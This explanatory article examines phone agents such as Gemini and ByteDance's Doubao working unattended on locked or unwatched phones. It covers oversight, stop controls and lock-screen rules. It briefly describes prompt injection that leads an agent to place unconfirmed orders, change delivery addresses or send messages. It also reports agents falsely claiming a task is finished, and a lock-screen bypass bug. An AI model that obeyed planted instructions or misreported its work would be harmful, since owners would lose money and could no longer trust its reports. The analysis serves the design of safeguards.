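# Phone agents that keep working while the phone is locked or the owner is away

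## What it means for a phone agent to work unattended

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks in the apps on a person's phone. The owner gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as ordering groceries for a parent, and the agent opens the shop's app, finds the items and fills the cart. Google announced one in February 2026 as a beta feature of its Gemini assistant. It works in a few food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps on recent Pixel and Samsung phones. ByteDance, Apple and OpenAI have taken their own approaches to similar systems.

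A phone agent works unattended when its owner is not watching it act. The owner may be answering a message on the same phone, may have locked it and put it in a pocket, or may be asleep. The opposite is live oversight, in which a person follows the agent's actions as they happen and can stop it.

### The agent loop

Most phone agents repeat one short cycle. *Tandem* (2026), a paper on running such agents on a phone's own processor, describes a typical version. The agent reads Android's accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons, text fields and labels on the screen. It sends that description to a language model, along with fixed rules, the task, the name of the open app and the agent's own recent actions. The model returns an instruction, such as to tap a certain button, type "eggs" or declare the task finished. The agent carries this out, waits for the app to update, and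 reads the new screen. If an app supplies too few labels, the agent also sends the model a screenshot.

*Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026) treats each step as a mapping from three inputs to one output. With *q* for the task, *s* for the current screen and *h* for the history so far, the next action is

*a* = *f*(*q*, *s*, *h*).

The owner's only input to this formula is *q*, given at the start. After that, all input comes from the screen and the agent's own record, unless the system stops to ask the owner a question.

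One successful run is a limited guide to the next, because the agent does not replay a recording. In *PastForward*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran agents on a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. When an agent repeated an earlier action on a screen it had seen before, the same next screen followed only 52 to 59 percent of the time. A pop-up, for instance, may appear in one run and not in another.

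An agent can operate an app either by tapping through its screens or by calling a function that the app exposes. Google's framework for calling functions is AppFunctions. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) gives the example of Samsung's photo gallery. When the owner asks Gemini for pictures of a cat, Gemini calls the gallery's search function and returns the photos without anyone opening the gallery. This only works if a developer has written the function. In May 2026 Google was still testing the interface privately with apps such as the Korean messenger KakaoTalk, according to *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (McCullough, 2026). Tapping needs no work from the developer, so Google offers it for the many apps that expose no functions.

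Tapping through screens takes extra steps. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that tap with agents that type text commands into Android's debugging interface. Deleting one video took seven steps on the screen and three commands. Across 45 kinds of task, the tapping agents averaged 18.6 steps and the command agents 10.7, though the researchers had picked those tasks to suit commands. AppFunctions is a different interface, but it also saves steps by skipping the menus. Skipping them gives the owner less to watch. An owner who checks on a tapping agent halfway through a task can see a half-full cart, for example, while a function call shows nothing until the result arrives.

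### Why anyone would leave it alone

Phone agents are slow. Park and colleagues ran a small model on a Galaxy S26 Ultra and measured about 11 seconds per action: 2.62 seconds for the model to take in its input, 5.95 to write its answer and 2.52 for the app to respond. *MobileExplorer* (2026) reports that another small on-device model takes tens of seconds per decision, while the tap itself takes one or two seconds.

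Commercial agents are slow too. In *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive* (2026), Allison Johnson of The Verge waited nine minutes for Gemini to put together a teriyaki dinner, and found it excruciating to watch the agent hunt for a side dish that was plainly on the screen. In *Pixel 11 Pro Initial Review* (2026), 9to5Google's reviewer saw the feature as mostly useful for ride-hailing, but he was usually in a rush when he needed a car, so he typed the request himself.

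A phone agent that takes nine minutes to place an order saves its owner time only if the owner can do something else meanwhile. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people tried an agent that works in a web browser, and eight said they wanted to leave it running and come back to review its work. In an interview reported in *Google's Android chief lays out his vision* (Ahmed, 2026), Sameer Samat, who runs Android at Google, says that phones should not need micromanaging and that saving even five or ten minutes a day would be worthwhile.

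Accessibility is a better argument for unattended agents than saved time. Some people cannot easily operate a touchscreen because of poor sight, a tremor or an injured hand. An agent lets them use apps that they would otherwise have to ask another person to operate. Requiring the owner to watch every step and be ready to take over by hand would take this benefit away from the people who gain most from it.

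The early record is also fairly good. In five days of testing, Johnson had to correct very few orders, and Gemini never completed a purchase on its own. When it failed, it tended to fail in the first minute or two, because of problems such as a missing location permission or an old delivery address. This was one reviewer testing a handful of apps, so the results are weak evidence about rare failures. They do suggest that a common failure does little harm, since the owner comes back to an order that never got started.

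Google's agent works in the background by default, but Google calls monitoring the most important protection against risk in its help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. A footnote to Google's February announcement also reads "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed."

### One grocery order, three conditions

Suppose an owner asks a phone agent to order the week's groceries for delivery.

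In the first case the agent works in the background while the owner reads the news on the same phone. The shop's app runs out of view, in Gemini's case on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. The owner sees an activity indicator, which for Gemini is an icon at the top of the screen (Johnson, *Gemini's task automation is here and it's wild*, 2026) and a notification from which the owner can open a live view, take control or stop the task. Google has also described Android Halo, a fixed spot in the status bar where agents will report progress and ask questions (Sharma, *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work*, 2026). The owner will probably miss the moment when the agent picks the wrong milk, but can answer within seconds if the agent asks which milk to buy.

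Now the owner locks the phone and walks to the bus. The lock screen hides the cart and may show little more than a notification. Inspecting the order or taking it over requires unlocking the phone, which takes seconds if the owner thinks to do it. Whether the agent makes any progress while the phone is locked depends on the phone maker's rules, which are changing. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) describes unreleased Android code that would let approved apps work behind a locked screen.

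In the third case the owner is away or asleep, so they won't see what the phone displays or press the stop button. If the agent asks a question about milk, it won't get an answer until morning.

Locking and absence often go together, but a phone can be unlocked while its owner is away or locked while its owner is present. If the owner leaves an unlocked phone on the kitchen table while taking out the rubbish, the cart can be visible and every control works, but the only person entitled to use them is outside. A child or flatmate could add items or confirm the order in the owner's name. When the owner is holding a locked phone, the cart is hidden, but the owner can get to it with a fingerprint. A rule that checked only the lock would wrongly treat the first phone as supervised and the second as unsupervised.

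### What a lock does

NIST, the US standards institute, includes a "device lock" in its catalogue of security controls for users who step away from a machine for a while but do not want to log out. The lock blocks access until the user authenticates again, and an optional addition replaces the display's contents with a neutral image. NIST warns that locking is no substitute for logging out at the end of the day.

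NIST's catalogue covers stopping programs separately, under "session termination". Ending a session ends its processes, but NIST makes an exception for those the user created specifically to continue afterwards. A grocery order that an owner starts before leaving the house looks much like such a process.

A lock hides content and requires proof of identity, but the phone keeps running. Music still plays and alarms still ring. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* says Gemini can set timers, turn on the flashlight and control a smart thermostat, among other things, without an unlock. Gemini asks for an unlock when a request involves personal content such as a calendar. These rules depend on the type of request, and a phone maker has to decide whether a half-finished shopping task can continue without an unlock.

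A lock is also weak evidence that the owner has left. Phones lock themselves after a period without touches, even if the owner is sitting beside them, and a phone left on the kitchen table stays unlocked until that period ends.

### When a stop control helps

A stop control is a button or gesture that ends the agent's task. It prevents a harm only if the owner gets to it in time:

time to notice + time to judge + time to stop < time until harm.

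The three times on the left are consecutive because the owner judges only after noticing and stops the agent only after judging. Their sum and the time until harm are both measured from when the agent goes wrong. "Harm" here means the point after which the owner can no longer undo the result.

In an illustrative case, an agent takes one action every 4 seconds. It picks the wrong delivery address at the start and places the order at action 30, 2 minutes in, with a shop that does not allow cancellations. An owner who is using the phone might glance at the live view after 40 seconds, take 30 seconds to see what is wrong and 5 more to press stop. This stops the agent at 75 seconds, before it places the order. Another owner looks after 25 minutes. If the agent has gone on to other errands, this owner has missed 375 actions, and the groceries have been on their way to the wrong house for 23 minutes.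 Pressing stop can still halt the later errands, but it cannot cancel the order.

A slower agent leaves more time to catch a mistake. At the 11 seconds per action that Park and colleagues measured, an agent reaches its 30th action after about five and a half minutes. Their paper is about making agents 1.6 to 2.4 times faster on phones and similar devices, which would cut an 11-second action to about 5 to 7 seconds. The added speed makes agents more useful but leaves less time to catch mistakes.

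Noticing a problem can take longer than expected because it depends on attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of twelve people, found that participants could describe letting their oversight slip but might not recognise it while it was happening.

Judging an agent's work takes time even with full attention. In the last of their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people to judge whether the browser agent's finished runs had produced the correct result. With the ordinary display of the agent's steps, people took 233 seconds on average and were right 73 percent of the time. The runs answered research questions, which are harder to check than a shopping list. But even if checking a cart took half as long, it would use up nearly all of the two minutes in the example.

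A stop button only helps if the owner presses it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) observes that people avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and costly, and prefer to let the process run. An owner whose agent is eight minutes into a nine-minute order has the same reason to let it finish. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes a man who fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The danger on an escalator is visible and anyone may press the button, whereas a phone agent's mistake may be one line in a cart, and only the owner has the standing to intervene.

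Some actions leave the owner almost no time to stop them. Once the agent has sent a message to another person, no stop control can retrieve it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts emails to third parties and financial transactions as irreversible. It argues that where the remaining risk is unacceptable, reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough and the system needs a check beforehand, such as a confirmation prompt. With a prompt, the owner doesn't have to respond quickly. If the agent fills a shopping cart and waits for confirmation, an owner who looks after 25 minutes loses only an early delivery slot.

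Gemini aims to work unattended up to the last tap, which it leaves to the owner, but Google's pages differ on how reliably it does so. *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a Google store page, promises that Gemini never spends the owner's money before the owner has reviewed the details and confirmed. The help page lists completing a purchase without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make. It also warns that Gemini could place an order without confirmation because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text or images where an agent will read them to make it do something its owner did not ask for. The help page is the safer guide for an owner who plans to be asleep, because a pause that relies on the model recognising a checkout screen can fail if the model doesn't recognise it, whereas a payment that needs the owner's fingerprint can't go through until the owner wakes up and provides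 it.

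## Gemini and Doubao: running apps out of the owner's sight

Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao assistant both operate apps by reading the screen and tapping, but they gain access to those apps differently. Google built a restricted channel into Android that lets Gemini use a few apps at a time. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built its assistant into a phone's operating system, and some of the largest apps in China blocked it within days.

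### How Computer Control runs an app

Google's system for running apps out of the owner's sight is called Computer Control. According to Google's developer guide, *Android Computer Control*, only an AI assistant preinstalled by the phone's maker can use it. The assistant needs the ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission, which Android treats as privileged, so an app the owner downloads later, such as a rogue game, can't get it and use it to operate a bank app.

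If the owner asks for dinner from a restaurant app and then a ride to a friend's house, the assistant first requests a session from Android, naming the apps it needs. A session can cover up to six apps, which the assistant uses one after another. Android allows only one active session at a time.

The request makes Android itself show a permission dialog for those apps, so the assistant can't skip it. The dialog appears at the start, while the owner is still holding the phone, so they can answer it before walking away. Gemini's settings offer "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow".

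Once the owner agrees, Android starts the first app on a virtual display. Google likens this to casting a phone's screen to a television. The assistant then runs the usual agent loop on that display. It receives a screenshot, sends back a tap, a swipe or some text, and repeats with the next screenshot.

The app opens with its existing data on the phone, which would normally include the owner's login, so the agent acts as the owner from its first tap.

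Computer Control limits which apps the agent can access. Sharma reports that Samat, Google's Android chief, describes the virtual window as a container the agent can't leave. For example, an agent ordering dinner can't open a banking app that the owner never approved.

The container offers much less protection inside an approved app. A shopping app may hold a delivery address, a saved card and a chat with the driver. According to Google's help page, a prompt injection could make Gemini place an unconfirmed order, change the delivery address or send messages through the app's chat. None of these actions would require Gemini to leave the app. Google says in *Android's Agentic Future* that it is building new safeguards against prompt injection into Android, but gives no detail on how they work.

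The last part of the framework is handover, in which the assistant passes control to the owner, for example to confirm a transaction, or the owner asks to take over. Android enforces the list of apps, but according to Google's description the assistant decides when to offer a handover, so whether the agent pauses before a purchase depends on the assistant.

### What the owner sees and can press

An owner can start a task by holding down the power button and telling Gemini what to do. For some tasks, Gemini first shows a plan, which the owner can correct by typing a reply. Misunderstandings are easiest to fix at this point, because Gemini hasn't done anything in the app yet. An owner about to put the phone away should read the plan carefully.

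Gemini then works in the background, even if the owner closes the chat. The owner can tap "View progress", "Take control" or "Stop task". Stopping takes one tap from the notification or two from the chat.

If the owner leaves the live view, a small notification chip stays at the top of the screen. Google made it impossible to dismiss, so owners won't lose track of a running agent when they clear their notifications. The chip shows that Gemini is working, but the owner has to open the live view to check whether it is doing the task correctly.

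Google plans to show such updates more prominently in Android Halo, the status-bar spot for agents. According to Sharma, the owner will be able to minimise the agent's window into Halo, and agents other than Gemini will be able to use it too. Halo was still upcoming in July 2026.

Gemini may also stop and ask the owner to take over when a task requires entering a password or payment details, signing in, creating an account or finalising a transaction. For some other actions, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address, Gemini aims to ask for approval before doing the step itself.

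"Aims" is Google's own word, and the company is similarly careful in how it describes purchases. In its security post, Google writes that it designed Gemini to require confirmation before buying anything, which describes the intended behaviour but does not guarantee it.

### When nobody answers a handover

A successful Gemini task often ends with a request to the owner. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) shows an example with a DoorDash order. The owner gets a notification, headed "Finish up your task", that the order is ready, with a button to open DoorDash. According to Google's help page, the items may remain in the cart if the owner doesn't complete the order.

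For a grocery order, this is a mild failure. The owner hasn't spent anything, though the delivery slot may be gone. But the items are still in the cart. If the owner repeats the request the next morning, the agent could add the same milk and eggs again. An owner who shops by hand a week later might pay for the forgotten items without noticing.

An unanswered ride request can do more harm. One of Google's suggested prompts is "Schedule a ride for tomorrow". If the owner gives this instruction at bedtime and falls asleep before the confirmation appears, no car comes in the morning and the owner may miss a flight. Pausing for confirmation protects the owner from unwanted actions, but it can also stop a needed action from happening in time.

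The agent can also hand control back to the owner partway through a task, for instance at a sign-in page, and any later steps have to wait until the owner responds. Google admits that Gemini sometimes asks the owner to take over when it could normally do the step itself. This mistake delays the task by a few seconds if the owner is looking at the phone, but it can stall the task all night if the owner is asleep.

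Gemini may also report that a task is finished when it isn't, another mistake on Google's list. This is worse for an absent owner than a stalled task, where the owner can see from the waiting notification that something remains to be done. After a false report of success, the owner has no reason to check until the groceries fail to arrive.

Google gives no time limit for an unanswered handover in its help page or developer guide. It also doesn't specify whether a session waiting for its owner still counts as the one active session that Android allows. If it does, one unanswered question could hold up every later errand. This matters mainly to owners who can't answer promptly, such as someone who wants to queue several errands before a long flight.

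### Background work and the duty to monitor

Google promotes Gemini's background work as freeing the owner to do other things, yet relies mainly on the owner to monitor that work for protection. On its help page, Google also holds the owner responsible for what Gemini does during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases".

One way to reconcile these statements is to read "monitoring" as checking in from time to time. Google tells owners to be extra watchful when a task is important or a mistake could be a problem, which suggests that they can watch other tasks less closely. It also advises against using the feature for emergencies or tasks that involve sensitive information. On this reading, an owner can reasonably leave Gemini to refill a cart with last week's groceries, but should watch it book a car to the airport.

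This advice is sensible but limited, because the owner has to judge the risk from the request, before the agent has read anything in the app. A coffee order looks harmless, but a planted instruction could make the agent change the delivery address, which the next, larger order would also use. Google acknowledges that such instructions may be invisible to the owner, so even an owner who watches may see only the odd result and not its cause.

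There is a fair case for holding the owner responsible for a badly worded request, since only the owner knows which brand of milk they prefer. The case is weaker when a purchase goes through because Gemini failed to pause. Google designed that pause and encouraged the owner to do something else in the meantime, and an owner who does so has no practical chance to prevent the purchase. Google's wording still makes the owner responsible for it.

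These passages appeared on the help page in June 2026, when the page listed the feature only for the Pixel 10, Pixel 10 Pro, Pixel 10 Pro XL and Galaxy S26 series, in the United States and Korea. Google has since extended the feature to more phones and countries.

### Gemini in November 2026

Google extended the beta to the United Kingdom, India and Japan on 10 November 2026, according to *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026). In those countries it is open to adults with a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26. Gemini can now book restaurants as well as order food and rides.

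App automation is part of Gemini Intelligence, Google's package of Android features. Over the summer the package reached the Pixel 11, the Galaxy S26 series and Samsung's latest folding phones, the Z Fold8, Z Fold8 Ultra and Z Flip8. Thirumalai (2026), in *Gemini Intelligence*, then announced its arrival on the Pixel 10 and on Motorola's Signature 27, which opened for pre-order in the United States on 19 November. Keverenge (2026), in *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop*, reports that the Pixel 10 release covers all four models, including the Pro Fold.

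Later that month, a reviewer for Android Authority tried the feature on a Pixel 10 and described three errands in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026). Gemini first looked up Uber rides to the airport and reported the price of each type of car, noting that none included a surge charge. It then added groceries to a cart in Blinkit, an Indian delivery app, and repeated an old coffee order in Zomato, a food delivery app. Singh was satisfied with the results, though the two shopping tasks took some back-and-forth.

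That back-and-forth matters more for unattended use than the good results do, because it relied on Singh being there to answer. If he had sent the same requests and boarded a plane, the Uber comparison would probably have been ready when he landed, but the coffee order might have stalled at the first question. The Uber task also needed no final tap, because it asked only for information.

Singh had to review the checkout page and make the payments himself. He also had to grant permission for each app through a small pop-up that appeared after his request. Google had promised to add a setting later in the year for turning automation on app by app. Singh found no Gemini setting to switch the feature on, although Google's documentation mentions one. He could only find out whether he had the feature by asking Gemini to do something.

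Singh said he couldn't stop watching the agent work because it was such a novelty. His test therefore shows how Gemini performs while the user is watching. It offers little evidence about what happens when an owner has used the feature for six months and no longer watches.

### The Doubao phone and the apps that refused it

ByteDance released a preview of its phone assistant in December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a limited-release phone from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. The assistant runs on Doubao, ByteDance's language model. Scientific American's *The Her Talking Phone May Have Arrived* describes an assistant that runs at the operating-system level, reads the screen and uses apps to book tickets or fill in forms.

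This gave Doubao much wider reach than Gemini has through Computer Control. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, compares it to a master key. The assistant had blanket access to the screen and every app's content, and could tap as if it were the user. Banks objected that they couldn't tell the agent's actions from the owner's, which makes fraud harder to spot.

Many of China's biggest apps blocked the phone within days, including Taobao and Alipay, the shopping site and payment service of the technology company Alibaba. WeChat, the messaging app that much of China also uses for payments and bookings, followed. It said the phone had triggered its high-risk security controls.

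Critics of the phone called the agent a burglar. The phone's defenders thought rivals were protecting their business, because an agent that opens apps for the owner also chooses which shop gets the order. Sacks finds no consensus in China on whether security or commercial motives matter more. The two are hard to separate, since a company can have a real security worry and a commercial reason to act on it quickly.

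When an app blocks an agent, for whatever reason, the agent can't complete tasks that depend on that app without the owner's help. For example, an agent arranging dinner may need to read a WeChat message about when to meet. If WeChat blocks it, the owner can open the app and read the message aloud, but the agent can't finish the task while the owner is away.

The preview also raised a privacy problem. In a viral video, later removed, a user found their bank balance displayed on the Doubao phone and mirrored on other devices logged in to the same assistant. One video is weak evidence, but Sacks reports that others posted similar findings. If these users were right, locking the phone would not hide a balance already showing on another device.

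Other phone agents in China also had broad access to the screen. Sacks describes a study of six smartphones with AI agents by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank. The agents relied on accessibility services, which Android provides so that people with disabilities can operate a phone hands-free. These services exposed everything on the screen, including bank card passwords. Some of the phones switched the access off after a task, but others turned it on to hail a ride and left it on afterwards. By contrast, Google says that Gemini's automations stop as soon as the task is finished.

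### ByteDance's second attempt

ByteDance announced a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026. It went on sale two days later on the Nubia NaviX Ultra, which starts at 5,999 yuan. TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026) calls the phone the first mass-market device with this version. More than 370,000 people had reserved one through the retailer JD.com, according to *豆包手机NaviX Ultra实测* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 快科技. Owners of the older M153 were also due to receive the new software.

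The assistant can work through jobs of several hundred steps that last tens of minutes. If a job took 300 steps over half an hour, for example, the agent would act every six seconds, and an owner who glanced at the phone every five minutes would see about one step in fifty. Few people would watch such a job from start to finish, so long jobs almost unavoidably run unattended for some of the time.

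ByteDance treats the function as unfinished. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company offers phone operation as a beta, which works through simulated taps and supported tools. ByteDance also conceded that the agent's reliability and its ability to work across apps still need improvement, according to *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

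The largest change is ByteDance's Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets an app's developer allow or refuse automation and rule out particular operations. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reports that ByteDance promised to respect refusals.

*“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), describes how Doubao would treat apps whose developers stay silent. For 30 days from 14 September, it would operate a third-party app only if the developer had agreed. After that, ByteDance would begin to open silent developers' apps to the agent according to their level of risk. Apps whose developers had refused by email or through SAEP would stay off limits permanently.

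Because of the first of these rules, the new phone's assistant could do little outside ByteDance's own apps. On launch day, a reporter for National Business Daily asked it to post, order takeaway and shop in apps including WeChat, Taobao, the delivery service Meituan and the social network Xiaohongshu. None of these requests worked, though the assistant could operate ByteDance's apps.

A reporter for the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) had a similar experience ordering coffee. In *豆包AI手机来了！优先支持字节系产品调用* (2026), the assistant couldn't place the order through JD.com or Taobao's quick-delivery service and suggested Douyin, ByteDance's own video app, which also sells local services. A few apps from other companies did work, including the ride-hailing service Cao Cao.

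In the coffee order, the assistant asked before changing shops, so the reporter could see the suggestion and turn it down. An owner who had put the phone away would depend on the assistant to wait for an answer. If it switched without asking, the owner might never learn that another shop had the same coffee for less.

Google and ByteDance thus ask different people for consent. Computer Control needs the owner's permission, and the developer's guide doesn't require anything of the app. SAEP gives the app's developer a veto that the owner can't override. The veto keeps Doubao users from delegating many useful tasks, but it helps with unattended work because the agent can read a refusal before it starts. This is easier on an absent owner than a security block that stops the agent halfway through.

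### Doubao on a locked screen

The NaviX Ultra has a physical assistant button with a fingerprint reader. One press identifies the owner and calls the assistant, even from the lock screen, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手发布消费者版本* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. The owner doesn't have to unlock the phone first. In ByteDance's example, the owner asks for a car to the office, and the assistant confirms the usual address, chooses a type of car and starts the order.

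ByteDance set out its rules on locking in a security white paper for the first phone, which the computing company Phala translated in *Doubao Phone* (2025). Anyone who calls the assistant on a locked phone has to authenticate before it will carry out advanced operations or look up sensitive data. This rule covers the start of a task, but the white paper does not address a task that is already running when the screen locks. ByteDance does not appear to have made a public statement on that case.

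A Doubao task can easily outlast the phone's automatic lock timer, so the screen could lock early in a long job unless the agent's own taps keep the phone awake. The agent might then carry on, pause until the owner returns, or abandon the work. ByteDance hasn't published which of these happens, so an owner would have to find out by trying it with a harmless task.

The white paper is clearer about when the agent must stop and ask. High-risk operations need a second confirmation from the owner, and ByteDance's list has six categories:

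- permissions and privacy settings
- financial transactions
- control of the system and device
- operations with legal or compliance requirements
- high-risk actions that are irreversible
- health and medical data

ByteDance's category for irreversible actions is a useful addition to a list like Google's. Google names particular steps, such as signing in or finalising a transaction, so its list could miss a harmful step that nobody thought to name. ByteDance's category could cover that step if the agent recognises it as irreversible. The agent has to judge this from a screenshot, perhaps in an app it has never operated before.

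The fingerprint button establishes who started the task, but the white paper does not specify whether the second confirmation also needs a fingerprint. Twenty minutes later, the owner may be in another room. If a tap is enough, anyone who picks up the unlocked phone could approve the payment.

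## Android's lock screen: what it blocks and the exception Google is building

ByteDance has not published what its agent does if the phone locks in the middle of a job. Far more is public about how Android handles locking, because Google publishes Android's documentation and much of its source code. Ordinary apps lose access to the screen when an Android phone locks, but Google has written code that would let a few trusted assistants keep working.

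### One lock for every display

An Android phone can have several displays at once, such as a plugged-in monitor or an agent's virtual display. The Android Open Source Project's *Lock screen*, a guide for companies that build Android devices, explains that all displays share one locked state. If the owner presses the power button, the monitor should lock together with the phone's screen, so that a thief can't use one to see what is locked on the other.

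On a public display, such as the monitor, Android draws a lock screen over everything except apps that have asked to appear on top of it, as an alarm clock might. It draws no lock screen on a private display, which belongs to the app that created it. Android hides the apps running there by default, but according to the guide, the display's creator is responsible for protecting their content.

An agent's virtual display doesn't appear on the phone's screen, but the assistant can show it in a live view. If that view opened over the lock screen, anyone holding the phone could read the owner's address from a grocery order. The assistant's maker is responsible for preventing this.

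### Screen capture ends when the phone locks

An agent downloaded from an app store doesn't have Gemini's privileged access to virtual displays. To get screenshots, it may have to use MediaProjection, Android's interface for recording the screen or casting it to a television. According to Google's developer guide *Media projection*, an app must ask for the owner's consent before every capture session. Since Android 15 QPR1, an interim update, each session also ends as soon as the phone locks.

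Locking the phone now stops screen captures started by third-party apps. In earlier versions, an app could keep capturing the screen after the owner locked the phone, according to Android Authority's *Android 15 QPR1 brings another new method to stop your screen shares* (2024). Google was concerned that people were exposing private information, such as their finances, without realising they were sharing their screens. Someone who forgets to stop sharing after a video call can now end the capture by pressing the power button.

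The rule also broke DisplayLink Presenter, a legitimate app that copies a phone's screen to a monitor connected by USB and had been in Google's app store since 2016. While the update was in beta, one of the app's developers complained on the Google Issue Tracker that the monitor went blank when the phone locked and stayed blank after the owner unlocked the phone.

The developer explained why the app couldn't recover by itself. Restoring the picture required a new virtual display, which required a new capture session and therefore the owner's permission. The app had to open a window to ask for permission, but only its background service was still running, and Android 10 and later restrict background services from opening windows.

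A Google employee replied that MediaProjection was not meant for connected monitors and suggested a wake lock, which keeps a phone awake. Another employee suggested the permission to draw over other apps, which would let DisplayLink open its request from the background. The developer pointed out that Android grants that permission automatically only during a capture, but DisplayLink needed it afterwards. The developer had asked Google to pause captures during a lock and resume them later, but Google's guide still lists locking as a reason a session can end.

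A third-party agent that relies on screen capture has the same problem. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) describes a phone agent that Google demonstrated in 2025, which used MediaProjection to capture the screen and Android's accessibility interface to tap. If the owner of a similar agent locks the phone three minutes into a nine-minute grocery order, the screenshots stop. When the owner unlocks the phone, the cart is still a third full, and the agent needs the owner's consent again before it can continue.

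Even without the cut-off, such an agent couldn't do much on a locked phone, because it operates the phone's own screen and the lock screen now covers the shop's app. The lock screen would also block an agent that reads the accessibility tree, even though that agent doesn't need screen capture.

A wake lock could keep the agent going by preventing the phone from locking automatically, but an owner who wanted a long job done overnight would then have to leave the phone unlocked until morning. This is a good argument for an official exception, because some owners will leave their phones unlocked if an agent can't run while the phone is locked.

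### What Gemini can do from the lock screen

Owners can talk to Gemini without unlocking the phone. Google's help page on the lock screen, in its March 2026 version, lists a range of tasks that Gemini can do there:

- answer general questions, give directions, and search for videos, hotels and flights
- set alarms and timers, control music, change the volume and turn on the flashlight
- control most smart-home devices
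- create reminders, calendar events, notes and lists
- read and reply to messages in notifications
- make calls and send text messages, if the owner has allowed it

Two settings control what Gemini can do while the phone is locked. "Use Gemini without unlocking" lets it answer general questions, and "Allow calls and messages without unlocking" lets it make calls and send messages. Even with both on, personal content can require an unlock.

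In Google's examples, Gemini can add an event to the calendar while the phone is locked but can't read the calendar aloud. Hearing the week's appointments could let a stranger work out when the owner's home is empty, whereas adding a dentist appointment reveals nothing. A grocery order is harder to classify because the agent has to read the owner's address and past orders to place it.

Google's list doesn't include screen automation. Gemini operates apps through Computer Control sessions, and Android refuses to start one while the phone is locked, according to a copy of the code hosted by the e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android. The assistant gets an error and can try again later.

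This check used to refuse a session whenever the lock screen was showing. Google's engineers changed it to refuse one only if the phone is actually locked. This matters for phones whose lock screen opens with a swipe, because they have no PIN and anyone who picks one up could pass the new check.

### Stopping a task without unlocking

Google has not documented whether the notification for a running task appears on a locked phone, or whether its "Stop task" button works before the user unlocks the phone.

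Under Android's general notification rules, the button might appear on one owner's lock screen but not on another's, because owners can hide notifications there. Developers can also make a notification's button require an unlock.

An owner holding the phone loses only a few seconds by having to unlock it first. This matters more when the owner has left the phone at home, realises at work that the agent is ordering from the wrong shop, and calls a flatmate for help, because the flatmate can press a button on the lock screen but can't unlock the phone without the PIN.

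If the stop button worked without a PIN, strangers and children could press it too, but the usual harm would be an unfinished order. "View progress" and "Take control" could do more harm by showing a stranger the owner's address or letting them operate the app. Google should put the stop button on the lock screen and require an unlock for the other two.

### Who else might be using a locked phone

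A lock lets the phone's maker enforce a simple rule that nobody can reach the owner's apps until someone has proved who they are. An agent that works behind the lock screen is an exception to that rule, and any flaw in the exception could help someone other than the owner.

Gemini's lock-screen features have already had such a flaw. In July 2026, *This Android lock screen bug lets anyone text using Gemini* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that someone holding a locked phone could use Gemini to send text and WhatsApp messages without the PIN. The messages would appear to come from the owner, so a thief could ask the owner's family for money.

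The same flaw let a person turn an app's permissions back on after the owner had revoked them, according to Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (2026). Google intended these actions to require the PIN, but Gemini let people bypass it. Google acknowledged the problem in May, and a fix was on its way in July. If an assistant could also operate shopping apps on a locked phone, a similar flaw could cost the owner money.

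Malware is a danger even when the phone stays with its owner. *Klopatra* (2025), a report by the fraud-prevention company Cleafy, describes a banking trojan that had infected more than 3,000 Android phones, mainly in Spain and Italy. The criminals behind it controlled the phones remotely and preferred to work at night, when a phone was charging and its owner was probably asleep. They kept the screen black, unlocked the phone with a stolen PIN, and made bank transfers.

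A long agent job suits the same hours for the same reasons, because the phone has power and nobody needs it. To a bank, a legitimate agent paying a bill at 3 a.m. could look a lot like the trojan. Chinese banks raised a similar objection to Doubao.

The lock did make the criminals' work harder, since they had to steal the PIN before they could use the phone. Malware that got permission to operate apps behind the lock screen could skip that step, which is a strong reason for Google to limit any exception to assistants that it or the phone's maker has vetted.

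### A virtual display that stays unlocked

Android has had one exception of this kind since Android 13. The Android Open Source Project's *Companion app streaming* describes a feature that runs a phone's app on a virtual display and streams it to another device, such as a tablet. An app with the necessary privileges can create displays that stay unlocked, so the owner could answer a message from the tablet while the phone sits locked in a bag. A person is still operating the app.

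In October 2025, before Google had announced Computer Control, Android Authority found the corresponding option for agents in a test version of Android 16 QPR2. In the unreleased code, an assistant requesting a session had to specify whether its virtual display should stay unlocked and usable while the phone was locked. The owner still had to unlock the phone before the session could begin.

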